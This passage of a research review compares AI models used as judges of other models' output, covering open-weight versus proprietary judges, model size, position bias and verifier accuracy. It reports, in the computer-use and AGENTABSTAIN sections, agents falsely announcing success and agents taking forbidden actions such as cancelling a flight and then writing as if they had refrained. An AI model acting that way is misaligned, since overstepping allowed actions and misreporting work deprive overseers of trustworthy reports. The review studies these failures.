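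Qwen3-32B did this even though the researchers' software could not read 4.8% of its verdicts and counted them as wrong, whereas the software could read all of Gemini's. Qwen3-32B also finished well ahead of three much larger open-weight judges: two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and the older Qwen2.5-72B.

Several features of the study make these small gaps unreliable. One annotator labeled each pair and a second person reviewed the label, so we don't know how often two people labeling independently would have agreed. Mikhailov and colleagues used the test items themselves to choose the prompt for each language. They also averaged the scores over languages, so 86 Spanish pairs count as much as 1,242 English ones. The order of the next few judges doesn't look solid, but Gemini's first place does, because it had the best Macro-F1 in six of the seven languages.

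### Runs of computer-use agents

Proprietary judges have their clearest lead in judging AI agents that operate a computer. Such an agent carries out an instruction, such as editing a file or finding something on a website, by clicking, typing and sometimes running commands. The judge decides whether the agent completed the task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android phones, some of them a hundred steps long. Three annotators examined each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents, built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, failed in 57% of the runs.

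Each of the 27 judges received the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The ten most accurate judges were all proprietary. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 89.7% accuracy, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5% each. The most accurate open-weight judges were Kimi K2.5 at 85.9% and Qwen3.5-397B at 85.8%.

With 1,019 runs, each score has a standard error of about one point, so a gap of 3.8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The study tested 17 proprietary judges and 10 open-weight ones, but if all judges were equally good, the larger number would give the proprietary side an advantage of only about a quarter of a point. Favoritism toward related agents is also unlikely to explain the gap, at least for GPT-5.5, since no OpenAI model produced any of the runs. But newer open-weight judges beat older proprietary ones. GPT-4o came 22nd with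 81.0%, almost five points behind Kimi K2.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how one counts errors. Sun and colleagues also scored the judges on 284 especially hard runs, mostly ones that the annotators had disagreed about. Many of these are false successes, in which the agent announces that it has finished although it has not. About 70% of the hard runs failed, so a judge that answered "fail" every time would score 69.7%, exactly as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of successes the judge accepted and the share of failures it caught:

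| Judge | Access | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open-weight | 91.9% | 43.9% | 58.5% | 67.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 83.7% | 42.1% | 54.8% | 62.9% |

Qwen3.5-397B is 11.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on plain accuracy but 1.8 points behind on balanced accuracy, where it is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Both balanced-accuracy gaps are within the noise, since the standard error on so few runs is about 3 points. The open-weight judge may therefore be nearly as good at telling success from failure, but much more likely to say "success".

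For many purposes the leniency is still a serious fault. Qwen3.5-397B accepted 56% of the hard failures, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who used Qwen's verdicts for training would reward agents for claiming success they had not achieved. But leniency may be easier to correct than a lack of understanding. Sun and colleagues suggest explicitly telling the judge to verify that the task is complete, though they did not test this.

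The best judges are also expensive. Judging the full set once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. This is affordable for an evaluation, but not for training runs that need millions of verdicts.

### Harmful content and refusals

Few broad comparisons cover the detection of harmful answers. The most relevant is *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), which started with 30 open-weight and 7 proprietary models. Of its 534 items, 416 test whether a judge can detect unwanted output, such as instructions for a crime, personal data or a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). The rest concern factual correctness and whether two statements mean the same thing.

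The study eliminated models that could not produce verdicts in the required format, were too slow for their accuracy, or did badly on a subset of the items. Eight open-weight and four proprietary models reached the final round, where GPT-4o came first with each of three prompts and achieved an F1 of 0.96 with the best prompt. Biskupski and Kleber recommend several open-weight models with at least 32 billion parameters as alternatives, along with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. All the open-weight finalists above 9 billion parameters had averaged more than 0.90 in the earlier round, so GPT-4o's lead over the best of them is probably no more than a few points.

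That lead was measured against one person's labels, so there is no way to tell whether a second person would score higher or lower than 0.96. GPT-4o also wrote all of the answers in the personal data set and some in the jailbreak set. And it was a strong model compared with the other judges, which included no open-weight model above 70 billion parameters.

Three of the seven proprietary judges, OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, had no final score because the company's content filters blocked many of the inputs. Open weights remove the filter between the user and the model, but the model itself may still refuse, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did when asked to grade harmful content.

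Proprietary judges also scored higher on the safety labels in PRIMEAPE, but these labels provide limited evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Macro-F1 of 46.1 for picking the less harmful answer, GPT-5 had 45.3, Claude Sonnet 4 had 40.4 and Qwen3-32B had 40.0. A judge that always declared a tie would get 39.4. People saw no difference in harm in 94.6% of the pairs, so only about 120 pairs in seven languages contain a safety preference. The judges differed mostly in whether they recognized that neither answer was more harmful. In Yoruba, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models were right only 6% of the time because they almost always picked one answer over the other. The annotation rules also excluded refusals, and Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the benchmark is not a full test of safety.

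*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back from harmful or mistaken actions. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that an agent should carry out and one that it should decline or ask about. In one example, an agent cancels a customer's flight before checking whether it can book another. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the agent's final message amounted to a refusal.

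Two features of this setup would affect any judge, open-weight or proprietary. First, the prompt states whether the agent was supposed to act or hold back, and warns that this hint may be wrong. If the judge relies on the hint, it will pass too many agents, and its agreement with people will overstate how well it would do without the hint. Second, the judge reads only the agent's final message, so a larger or stronger judge with the same prompt would not see the agent's actions either. In 98 runs, the agent took the forbidden action and then wrote as if it had refrained. GPT-5.4 counted these as refusals, and the agents failed only because a separate program had checked the log of their actions.

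### Who won, and on what

Proprietary judges have the largest lead over open-weight ones when the judge must work out what happened, as in the computer-use runs, and a smaller lead or none when it is given a reference answer or an expert's criterion. This fits the gap between writing and judging in ProfBench, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in models, dates and measures as well as tasks.

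The rankings also omit Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest proprietary and open-weight models of December 2026. The newest judges they include are models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If open-weight judges lag proprietary ones by a few months, as open-weight models generally do, the best of them may now match the proprietary judges that led in OSReward, but no study here has tested this.

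The table compares the best open-weight judge with the best proprietary judge in each study. It excludes models trained specifically for the task and the mixture of settings chosen after the fact in ProfBench. Leads are in points except where the measure is kappa.

| Study | Task and measure | Best open-weight judge | Best proprietary judge | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Match with a known answer, kappa | Mixtral-8x22B, 0.813 | GPT-4.5, 0.806 | Open-weight by 0.007 |
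| *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* | Translations into logic, agreement with experts | Llama, closest of six judges | Newest models did worst | Open-weight |
| Wang and colleagues | Reports, one-token verdict, Macro-F1 | Kimi K2, 77.6 | GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 76.4 | Open-weight by 1.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | The same, minus bias index | Kimi K2, 75.2 | GPT-4.1, 75.4 | Proprietary by 0.2 |
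| Wang and colleagues | Reports, reasoning judges, minus bias index | gpt-oss-120b, 76.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.2 | Proprietary by 1.5 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Preferences, all five criteria, Macro-F1 | Qwen3-32B, 46.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49.4 | Proprietary by 2.9 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Preferences, overall quality only, Macro-F1 | Qwen3-32B, 51.0 | GPT-5, 49.8 | Open-weight by 1.2 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Preferences, safety only, Macro-F1 | Qwen3-32B, 40.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.1 | Proprietary by 6.1 |
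| Sun and colleagues | Computer-use runs, accuracy | Kimi K2.5, 85.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, 89.7 | Proprietary by 3.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | Hard computer-use runs, balanced accuracy | Qwen3.5-397B, 67.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, 69.7 | Proprietary by 1.8 |
| Biskupski and Kleber | Mostly harmful or unwanted output, F1 | Several, including Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o, 0.96 | Proprietary, probably by a few points |

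## Judging accuracy by size within one model family

Comparing judges within one family comes closer to isolating the effect of size than comparing judges from different companies. In most published series, accuracy rises steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Beyond roughly 30 billion, the gains are usually small, absent or hard to tell from noise. How much accuracy improves with size depends heavily on what the judge has to decide.

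### Qwen3 sizes and MiniMax releases

Yang and colleagues tested four dense Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four datasets. LLMBar pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that does not but is often more polished. Chatbot Arena contains public votes on chatbot answers, and PandaLM contains answer pairs that annotators labeled. In the fourth dataset, the judge scores technical-support answers on the three-level scale that Han and colleagues used.

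| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Change | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | +21.5 | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | +6.3 | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | −1.0 | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Technical support | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | −6.5 | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

On LLMBar, the 1.7B judge did no better than guessing, and the 4B judge scored 61.7%. Accuracy rose by 21.5 points from the 1.7B judge to the 32B judge. About 15 of those points came from the increase to 4B, and the other 6 or so came from the eightfold increase from 4B to 32B.

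This first step, on LLMBar and Arena, is also the only one that stayed significant after the correction mentioned earlier. Accuracy may still keep rising beyond 4B, because Yang and colleagues tested only neighboring sizes, and a slow rise can be too small to detect at any single step. Treating the LLMBar scores of the 4B and 32B judges as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the 6-point gap between them, and a paired test might well give a lower one.

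The two declines are small enough to be noise. A fall of 6.5 points on 200 items is about 1.3 standard errors, and the labels for these items are noisy too. The best judge's kappa was 0.620, higher than the 0.562 that people achieved. The flat result on PandaLM is more informative because there was room to improve. MiniMax-M2.7 scored almost 9 points higher than Qwen3-32B, and human agreement was higher still. Adding parameters to Qwen3 did not provide what a judge needs to do well on PandaLM, or much of what it needs on LLMBar, where GLM-5.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 22 points, slightly more than the whole gain from 1.7B to 32B.

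Yang and colleagues used four releases of MiniMax's M2 model (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7) to compare a series of releases with a series of sizes. Neighboring releases never differed by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise datasets, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference, even before correction. MiniMax trained the series mainly for agentic work, so its improvements may have had little to do with judging. The tests could also have missed small gains. If two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, reliably detecting a true 2-point gain takes about 3,900 pairs, almost twice as many as the Arena sample had.

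### Qwen3.5 from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters

The longest series comes from Cao and colleagues, who studied why judges disagree. They tested 21 open-weight judges, including seven sizes of Qwen3.5, on 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and humor. The accuracy figures come from 11,765 held-out pairs that have a winner in the reference labels.

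Six of the 17 datasets have benchmark labels, often based on which answer is correct or follows the instruction. The other 11 record preferences, mostly people's. The division is rough, since people may prefer an answer because it is correct. The last two columns of the table are plain averages of the accuracies that Cao and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Qwen3.5 judge | All test pairs | Benchmark labels | Preference labels |
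|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| 2B | 59.3% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| 4B | 63.8% | 74.9% | 60.1% |
| 9B | 66.7% | 77.4% | 62.7% |
| 27B | 70.8% | 82.1% | 66.8% |
| 122B (10B active) | 69.0% | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| 397B (17B active) | 69.1% | 82.2% | 64.5% |

Over all pairs, each doubling of model size raises accuracy by about 8.6 points between 0.8B and 2B, 4.5 points between 2B and 4B, and 2.5 points between 4B and 27B. Accuracy then drops by 1.7 points from 27B to 397B, which is unlikely to be chance with so many pairs. The difference between the two largest judges could easily be chance.

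Between 2B and 27B, accuracy rises by almost 24 points on the datasets with benchmark labels but by only 8 on the preference datasets. The Qwen3 results are similar, with a large gain on LLMBar, where one answer is objectively better, and a small gain on Arena's public votes. Teams therefore have more reason to pay for a mid-sized model when they need to judge correctness than when they want to predict what users like.

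Larger judges may score higher partly because they format their verdicts better, since unreadable verdicts count as errors. On a dataset of summaries, the 4B judge scored 33.7%, far below chance, and the 9B judge scored 50.1%. Unreadable verdicts or ties are a likely cause. In a separate analysis that kept only pairs with definite verdicts, the 4B judge had about 5,300 fewer usable pairs than the 27B judge. Without the summaries, the 4B judge would average 62.7% on preference labels and the 9B judge 63.9%, so accuracy would rise less between 4B and 27B.

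### Why the two largest Qwen3.5 judges do not improve

The most obvious explanation is architecture. The five smaller models are dense, while the two largest are mixtures of experts. The two largest fall between the 9B and 27B models in both active parameters and accuracy, so accuracy rises at every step when the judges are sorted by active parameters.

Meta's Llama 4 models provide a rough test of this idea. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. Maverick scored 67.5% on the same pairs and Scout 66.9%, a gap about the size of its standard error. Maverick also led by 0.6 points in Macro-F1 in the ProfBench results of Wang and colleagues. Almost quadrupling the total parameters made little difference when the number used per token stayed the same.

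Active parameters don't predict accuracy across families. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion parameters per token and scored 69.2%, level with the Qwen model that uses 17 billion. The dense Qwen3.5-4B, which also uses about 4 billion, scored 63.8%.

A second explanation is that the choice of pairs favored the 27B model. Before comparing the judges, Cao and colleagues screened the collection using judgments from Qwen3.5-27B that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. If this removed pairs that were hard for Qwen3.5-27B, its score would rise relative to those of the larger models in the family. The size of this effect can't be determined from the published accuracies, but it could easily be a point or two, which is all that separates the 27B judge from the larger ones.

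Subjective labels also limit the accuracy that even a perfect judge can achieve. On one dataset of Reddit preferences, all 21 judges scored between 46.8% and 61.5%. This limit can make accuracy level off as model size increases, but it can't explain why accuracy falls.

The three largest judges are level on benchmark labels, so the whole decline from 27B to 397B comes from preference labels. Nearly half of it comes from one dataset, the human votes on MT-Bench, which makes up less than 7% of the test pairs. The 27B judge scored 62.6% there, the 122B judge 50.6% and the 397B judge 51.3%. The 2B judge scored 65.0%, so higher accuracy on these pairs clearly doesn't reflect greater general ability. Without MT-Bench, the 27B judge's lead over the 397B judge shrinks from 1.7 points to about 1.0.

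The larger models may simply have declared more ties. The test includes only pairs with a winner, so a tie is always wrong, and a judge that declares ties between answers of similar quality loses points. The larger models may also have weighted the qualities of an answer differently from the people who voted. Cao and colleagues have some evidence on this. They set aside each judge's overall verdicts and used training labels from each dataset to fit how much each of its 87 attribute comparisons should count. With the new weights, the 397B judge averaged 76.2% over the 17 datasets, compared with 75.2% for the 27B judge and 74.8% for the 122B judge. On MT-Bench, the 397B judge went from 51.3% to 80.2%.

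The largest judge therefore detected at least as much about the answers as the 27B judge, but it combined its observations in a way that matched the labels less well, or did not pick a winner. Scores on benchmark labels were also level, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the decline. A mismatch with particular voters, plus some help to the 27B judge from the screening, fits the numbers better. Neither explanation is a reason to expect a still larger Qwen3.5 model to do better on these preference labels.

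### Other families on the same pairs

Four other model families in the study come in two or three sizes, and in each of them the larger judge scored higher.

| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7B, 58.7% | 14B, 64.5% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14B, 64.5% | 32B, 65.3% | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 | 26B (4B active), 69.2% | 31B dense, 71.6% | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, 109B, 66.9% | Maverick, 400B, 67.5% | 0.6 |
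| DeepSeek-V4 | Flash, 291B, 67.2% | Pro, 1.7T, 69.8% | 2.6 |

The R1-Distill judges also gain little above 14B, and they are dense models, so a slowdown can occur without a switch to mixtures of experts. Some families, such as DeepSeek-V4, continue to improve at very large sizes, although DeepSeek-V4 gains only 2.6 points with almost six times the parameters.

Size predicts accuracy even less well across families. Gemma-4-31B scored 71.6%, 1.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 55 times its size. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was both the largest judge, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the most accurate, at 72.7%. It has about 90 times as many parameters as Gemma-4-31B and scored 1.1 points higher, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors if the scores are independent.

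Kimi-K3's lead is much clearer on some of the harder datasets. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, it scored 93.5%, compared with 88.3% for Gemma-4-31B and 85.7% for Qwen3.5-397B. On a dataset about following instructions, it scored 73.8%, compared with 69.3% for Gemma and 65.3% for Qwen. These two datasets have only 154 and 202 test pairs, so they barely affect the overall score. A buyer who looked only at that score could conclude that the largest model is barely better, which may be wrong for the tasks where a strong judge is most useful.

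### Size series on professional reports

Wang and colleagues tested Llama judges with 1 to 405 billion parameters on ProfBench, limiting each to a one-word verdict. The overall score is again Macro-F1 minus the bias index.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 45.7 | 6.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2 | 7.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.2 | 10.1 | 63.1 |
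| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4 | 4.7 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.0 | 5.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.7 | 2.6 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.4 | 1.5 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 |

Agreement with the experts rises by 27.5 points from the 1B judge to the 8B judge, but by only 3.8 more from 8B to 405B. Going from 70B to 405B adds 1.6 points of Macro-F1 and raises the cost of the test from $0.22 to $4.54. The 405B judge was better than the 70B judge on physics, chemistry and consulting reports but 5 points worse on finance.

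Moving from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 at 70B raised the overall score by 3.4 points, and moving from 70B to 405B raised it by 0.9, but these gains depend on the bias index. On Macro-F1 alone, the newer generation adds 1.3 points and the larger size adds 1.6. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher overall than the 405B model because it treated the three writers more evenly, but the bias index is too noisy for a difference of 2 or 3 points to mean much. It is safer to conclude that the newer generation at the same size improved agreement with the experts about as much as an almost sixfold increase in parameters.

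Among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, whose sizes are undisclosed, the overall score rises by 20.8 points from nano to mini, and more than half of this gain comes from the bias index. GPT-4.1 nano's acceptance rate was 14.5 points too low for o3's criteria but almost exactly right on average for Grok 4's, so using it to rank the two models would have put o3 at a large disadvantage. Macro-F1 does not improve from mini to the full model.

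The GPT-5 judges show how much the advantage of size depends on whether the judge may reason before it answers. The table gives Macro-F1.

| Reasoning setting | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Gap between nano and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 63.2 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 13.8 |
| Low | 75.4 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 76.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 1.5 |
| High | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.3 | 1.4 |

A small amount of reasoning removed most of the gap. GPT-5 nano on the low setting wrote about 140 tokens per verdict and cost $0.48 for the whole test. GPT-5 on the minimal setting cost $7.29 and scored only 1.6 points higher on Macro-F1, and its bias index was larger. The open-weight gpt-oss judges, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, differed by no more than half a point at any reasoning setting. Comparing model sizes using one-word verdicts may therefore exaggerate how much a larger model would help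 a team that lets its judges reason, at least when experts have already written the criteria.

### Position bias and consistency

A larger judge may be less influenced by answer order as well as more accurate. Cao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B chose the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing answers on a single attribute, regardless of which answer came second, and excluded both models from their main analyses of agreement for this reason. The overall verdicts were collected in only one order, so they can't show how often reversing the answers would have changed a judge's choice. If each position held the better answer equally often, a judge that picked the second answer in 80% of its overall verdicts could be right on at most 70% of pairs.

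Yang and colleagues did swap the answers on LLMBar. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the MiniMax judges on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across their eight judges, higher accuracy went with fewer changes, with a correlation of −0.957. Part of this is arithmetic. When a verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in exactly one of the two orders, so

accuracy = (1 − f)c + f/2

where f is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes and c is the accuracy on the rest. For Qwen3-1.7B, with f = 0.32 and an accuracy of 46.3%, c comes to about 45%. The smallest judge was thus wrong more often than right even when it was consistent. Running each pair in both orders would have exposed its unstable verdicts but not made the stable ones reliable. Asking it repeatedly didn't help much either, since a majority of five votes scored 48.2%.

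Comparisons across families also find more position bias in small models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, so Qwen3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), models below 32 billion parameters generally had more severe position bias in every language tested, and both larger size and longer reasoning reduced it. That study covers models choosing among answer options in general, so its results may not apply exactly to judging.

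The trend has exceptions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges called Kev, trained to return a decision directly, with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest was close to chance, and going from 4B to 9B added 0 to 3 points of accuracy. But the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed with the order of the answers stayed at 38% to 39% as size increased. Users can't assume that a larger model from the same family is less sensitive to order, so they still need to run each comparison in both orders.

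Larger judges may also repeat their verdicts more reliably. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave Qwen3 judges of three sizes each item twice with the same prompt and again with a reworded one. In the table, the first number is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same with an identical prompt, and the second is the percentage after rewording.

| Task | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
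|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 91.2 / 85.2 | 93.0 / 88.8 | 99.6 / 95.2 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 90.8 / 87.0 | 96.0 / 93.2 | 99.2 / 95.2 |
| Which response is better? | 82.7 / 76.9 | 91.2 / 86.9 | 99.6 / 95.4 |
| How coherent is a summary, from 1 to 5? | 72.8 / 56.0 | 78.0 / 57.6 | 97.6 / 70.4 |

Both kinds of agreement rise with size on every task. Yet Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that size does not predict stability, because they isolate the effect of wording by subtracting agreement across reworded prompts from agreement across repeats of the same prompt. On relevance, for example, rewording lowered agreement by 3.2 points for the 8B judge, 0.4 for the 14B judge and 3.6 for the 32B judge. The 32B judge was much more consistent than the 8B judge when given the same prompt again, but no less sensitive to changes in wording.

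The raw numbers matter more to someone who only wants stable verdicts. A team that reworded its prompt for picking the better response would see about 23% of verdicts change with the 8B judge and fewer than 5% with the 32B judge. Some of the smaller models' instability may come from malformed answers, which made up 11.2% of the 8B judge's output on this task, 6.4% of the 14B judge's and none of the 32B judge's. If so, a stricter output format could close part of the stability gap without a larger model.

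### Why a family is not a clean experiment on size

A clean experiment would train models that differ only in parameter count. No developer is known to have done this for the families above. Yang and colleagues say only that their Qwen3 series is "closer to a parameter sweep" than their MiniMax series.

Models in one family can differ in architecture and generation as well as size. Qwen3.5 changes from dense models to mixtures of experts at exactly the point where accuracy stops rising. In ProfBench, the smallest Llama models come from Llama 3.2 and the larger ones from Llama 3.1, so the steepest rise in accuracy within the series partly reflects a comparison between two releases.

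Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can flatten the curve of accuracy against size, because the small model learns some of what the larger one learned and scores higher than it otherwise would. DeepSeek made the R1-Distill judges this way, by training existing models on the outputs of its much larger R1. Those existing models also differed in specialization, and the 7B judge started from one specialized in mathematics. This may have lowered its score, which would make the gain in accuracy from 7B to 14B look too large.

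Developers may also use different training data and post-training for each size. Post-training can affect accuracy more than any realistic change in size. In the results of Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had a Macro-F1 of 73.2, while Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, a version of the same 8-billion-parameter model with different post-training, had 59.3. That loss of 13.9 points is more than three times the gain from 8B to 405B. Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter version scored 69.6, also below Meta's 8B model. Both Nvidia models can reason at length, so asking for a one-word verdict may have lowered their scores, but a user choosing by size could not have predicted this.

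Newer releases usually scored higher, though the gains varied. On the pairs from Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.8 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, and Gemma-4-31B scored 4.4 points higher than the slightly smaller Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma gain is larger than the gain from tripling Qwen3.5's size from 9B to 27B.

The way a study scores unreadable verdicts can change how much accuracy appears to improve with model size. Cao and colleagues count these verdicts as wrong, whereas Yang and colleagues exclude them when calculating accuracy on pairs. Small models produce more unreadable verdicts, so counting them as wrong increases the measured gap between small and large models, while excluding them can hide a real weakness in the small ones.

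*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) removes one of these differences by giving Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters the same further training in judging. Accuracy rose steadily with size on the paper's own test and on four general judge benchmarks. Among judges that write out a verdict, larger ones were also less swayed by biases that the researchers added to the answers. Judges trained to output only a score were about equally resistant at every size. The models' initial training could still differ, but the result makes it harder to attribute the steep early part of the curve to uneven post-training alone. The series ends at 14 billion parameters, below the size at which Qwen3.5 levels off.

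## How task difficulty and the author of the answers affect judges

In the size series, larger judges gained most where one answer was objectively right, but those series did not control how hard the problems were or which models wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varied both. It studies verifiers, which are judges that decide whether a single solution is correct, and calls the model that wrote the solution the generator.

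### Fifteen models as generators and verifiers

The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in math, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 questions on logic, short texts and graduate-level science. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifiers did not see.

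Each of the 15 models first attempted every problem 64 times. A model's share of successful attempts measures its solving ability, and the average share across models measures how easy the problem is. Each model then verified answers from all 15, including its own. For each problem, it judged eight answers from each model, four right and four wrong if that model had produced enough of both. It wrote out its reasoning before giving each verdict.

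The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier. Their success at catching wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

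This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six balls in Bob's bag would work, but arrived at 1/5 and rejected the answer. Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning. It found them in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

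Some apparent verifier errors may come from the answer key. One logic problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The correct answer in the key is "Uncertain", because no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B answered "No" and was marked wrong, though most people would give the same answer. On items like this, more world knowledge can lower a judge's score.

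### Why strong generators' errors are harder to catch

Which model wrote an answer strongly affected whether verifiers caught its errors. In math, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong answer. The same drop in rejection rate appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. It persisted when the team tested Qwen3-235B, changed the verification prompt, or let two Qwen3 verifiers reason at length.

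Weak models make errors that a verifier can see by reading the answer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It wrote that an even prime plus an odd one gives an odd sum, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. A verifier can reject this without knowing that the correct answer is 13/18. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong result. To catch that, the verifier has to question the setup or solve the problem. When GPT-4.1-mini reviewed wrong answers, it found fewer contradictions, basic math mistakes and missing final answers as generators became stronger, which supports this explanation.

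Two other causes may contribute. Strong models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, and a verifier that makes the same mistake as the generator will accept the wrong answer. Answer keys also contain errors. When the key is wrong and a strong generator gives the right answer, a verifier that accepts that answer appears to have missed an error.

A judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whose answers it graded. A benchmark built from the answers of weak or old models makes every judge look better at catching errors than it will be on answers from current models. It may also hide a difference between an open-weight judge and a proprietary one if only one of them can find subtler mistakes.

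### Solving ability and verifying ability

On average across all problems, models that solve more problems also verify answers better, and the relation is nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues found a more complicated relation when they sorted the problems by difficulty. The table gives approximate figures for their math examples.

| Problems | Share of attempts that succeed | Solving ability and balanced accuracy |
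|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B solves 40% and Qwen3-32B solves 60%, but both verify at 70% |
| Medium | 40–50% | A model that solves 50% verifies at 70%, and Qwen3-32B solves 80% and verifies at 75% |
| Easy | 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, but verify about 10 points apart |

On hard problems, verifying ability in math rises slightly with solving ability and then levels off, while in the other subjects it stays flat. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable verification requires more solving ability than any of the models had. On medium problems, verifying ability rises almost linearly with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9, but the slope is shallow. In the example, 30 more points of solving ability come with only 5 more points of balanced accuracy.

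The paper describes the pattern on easy problems as saturated, in the sense that most of the stronger models solve almost all of them. Solving ability therefore no longer distinguishes these models, but they still differ in how well they spot other models' mistakes.

The medium example also shows that strong verifiers don't use all of their solving ability. A verifier could ignore the reasoning it was given, solve each problem itself, and accept an answer only if it matched its own. If it solved a share p of the problems, it would accept about a share p of the correct answers. It would also reject a wrong answer whenever its own was right, and sometimes when its own was wrong in a different way, so its TNR would be at least p. Its balanced accuracy therefore couldn't be much below p. Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of the medium problems, but its balanced accuracy as a verifier is 75%, so it would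 have done better by solving and comparing. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong math answers when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand.

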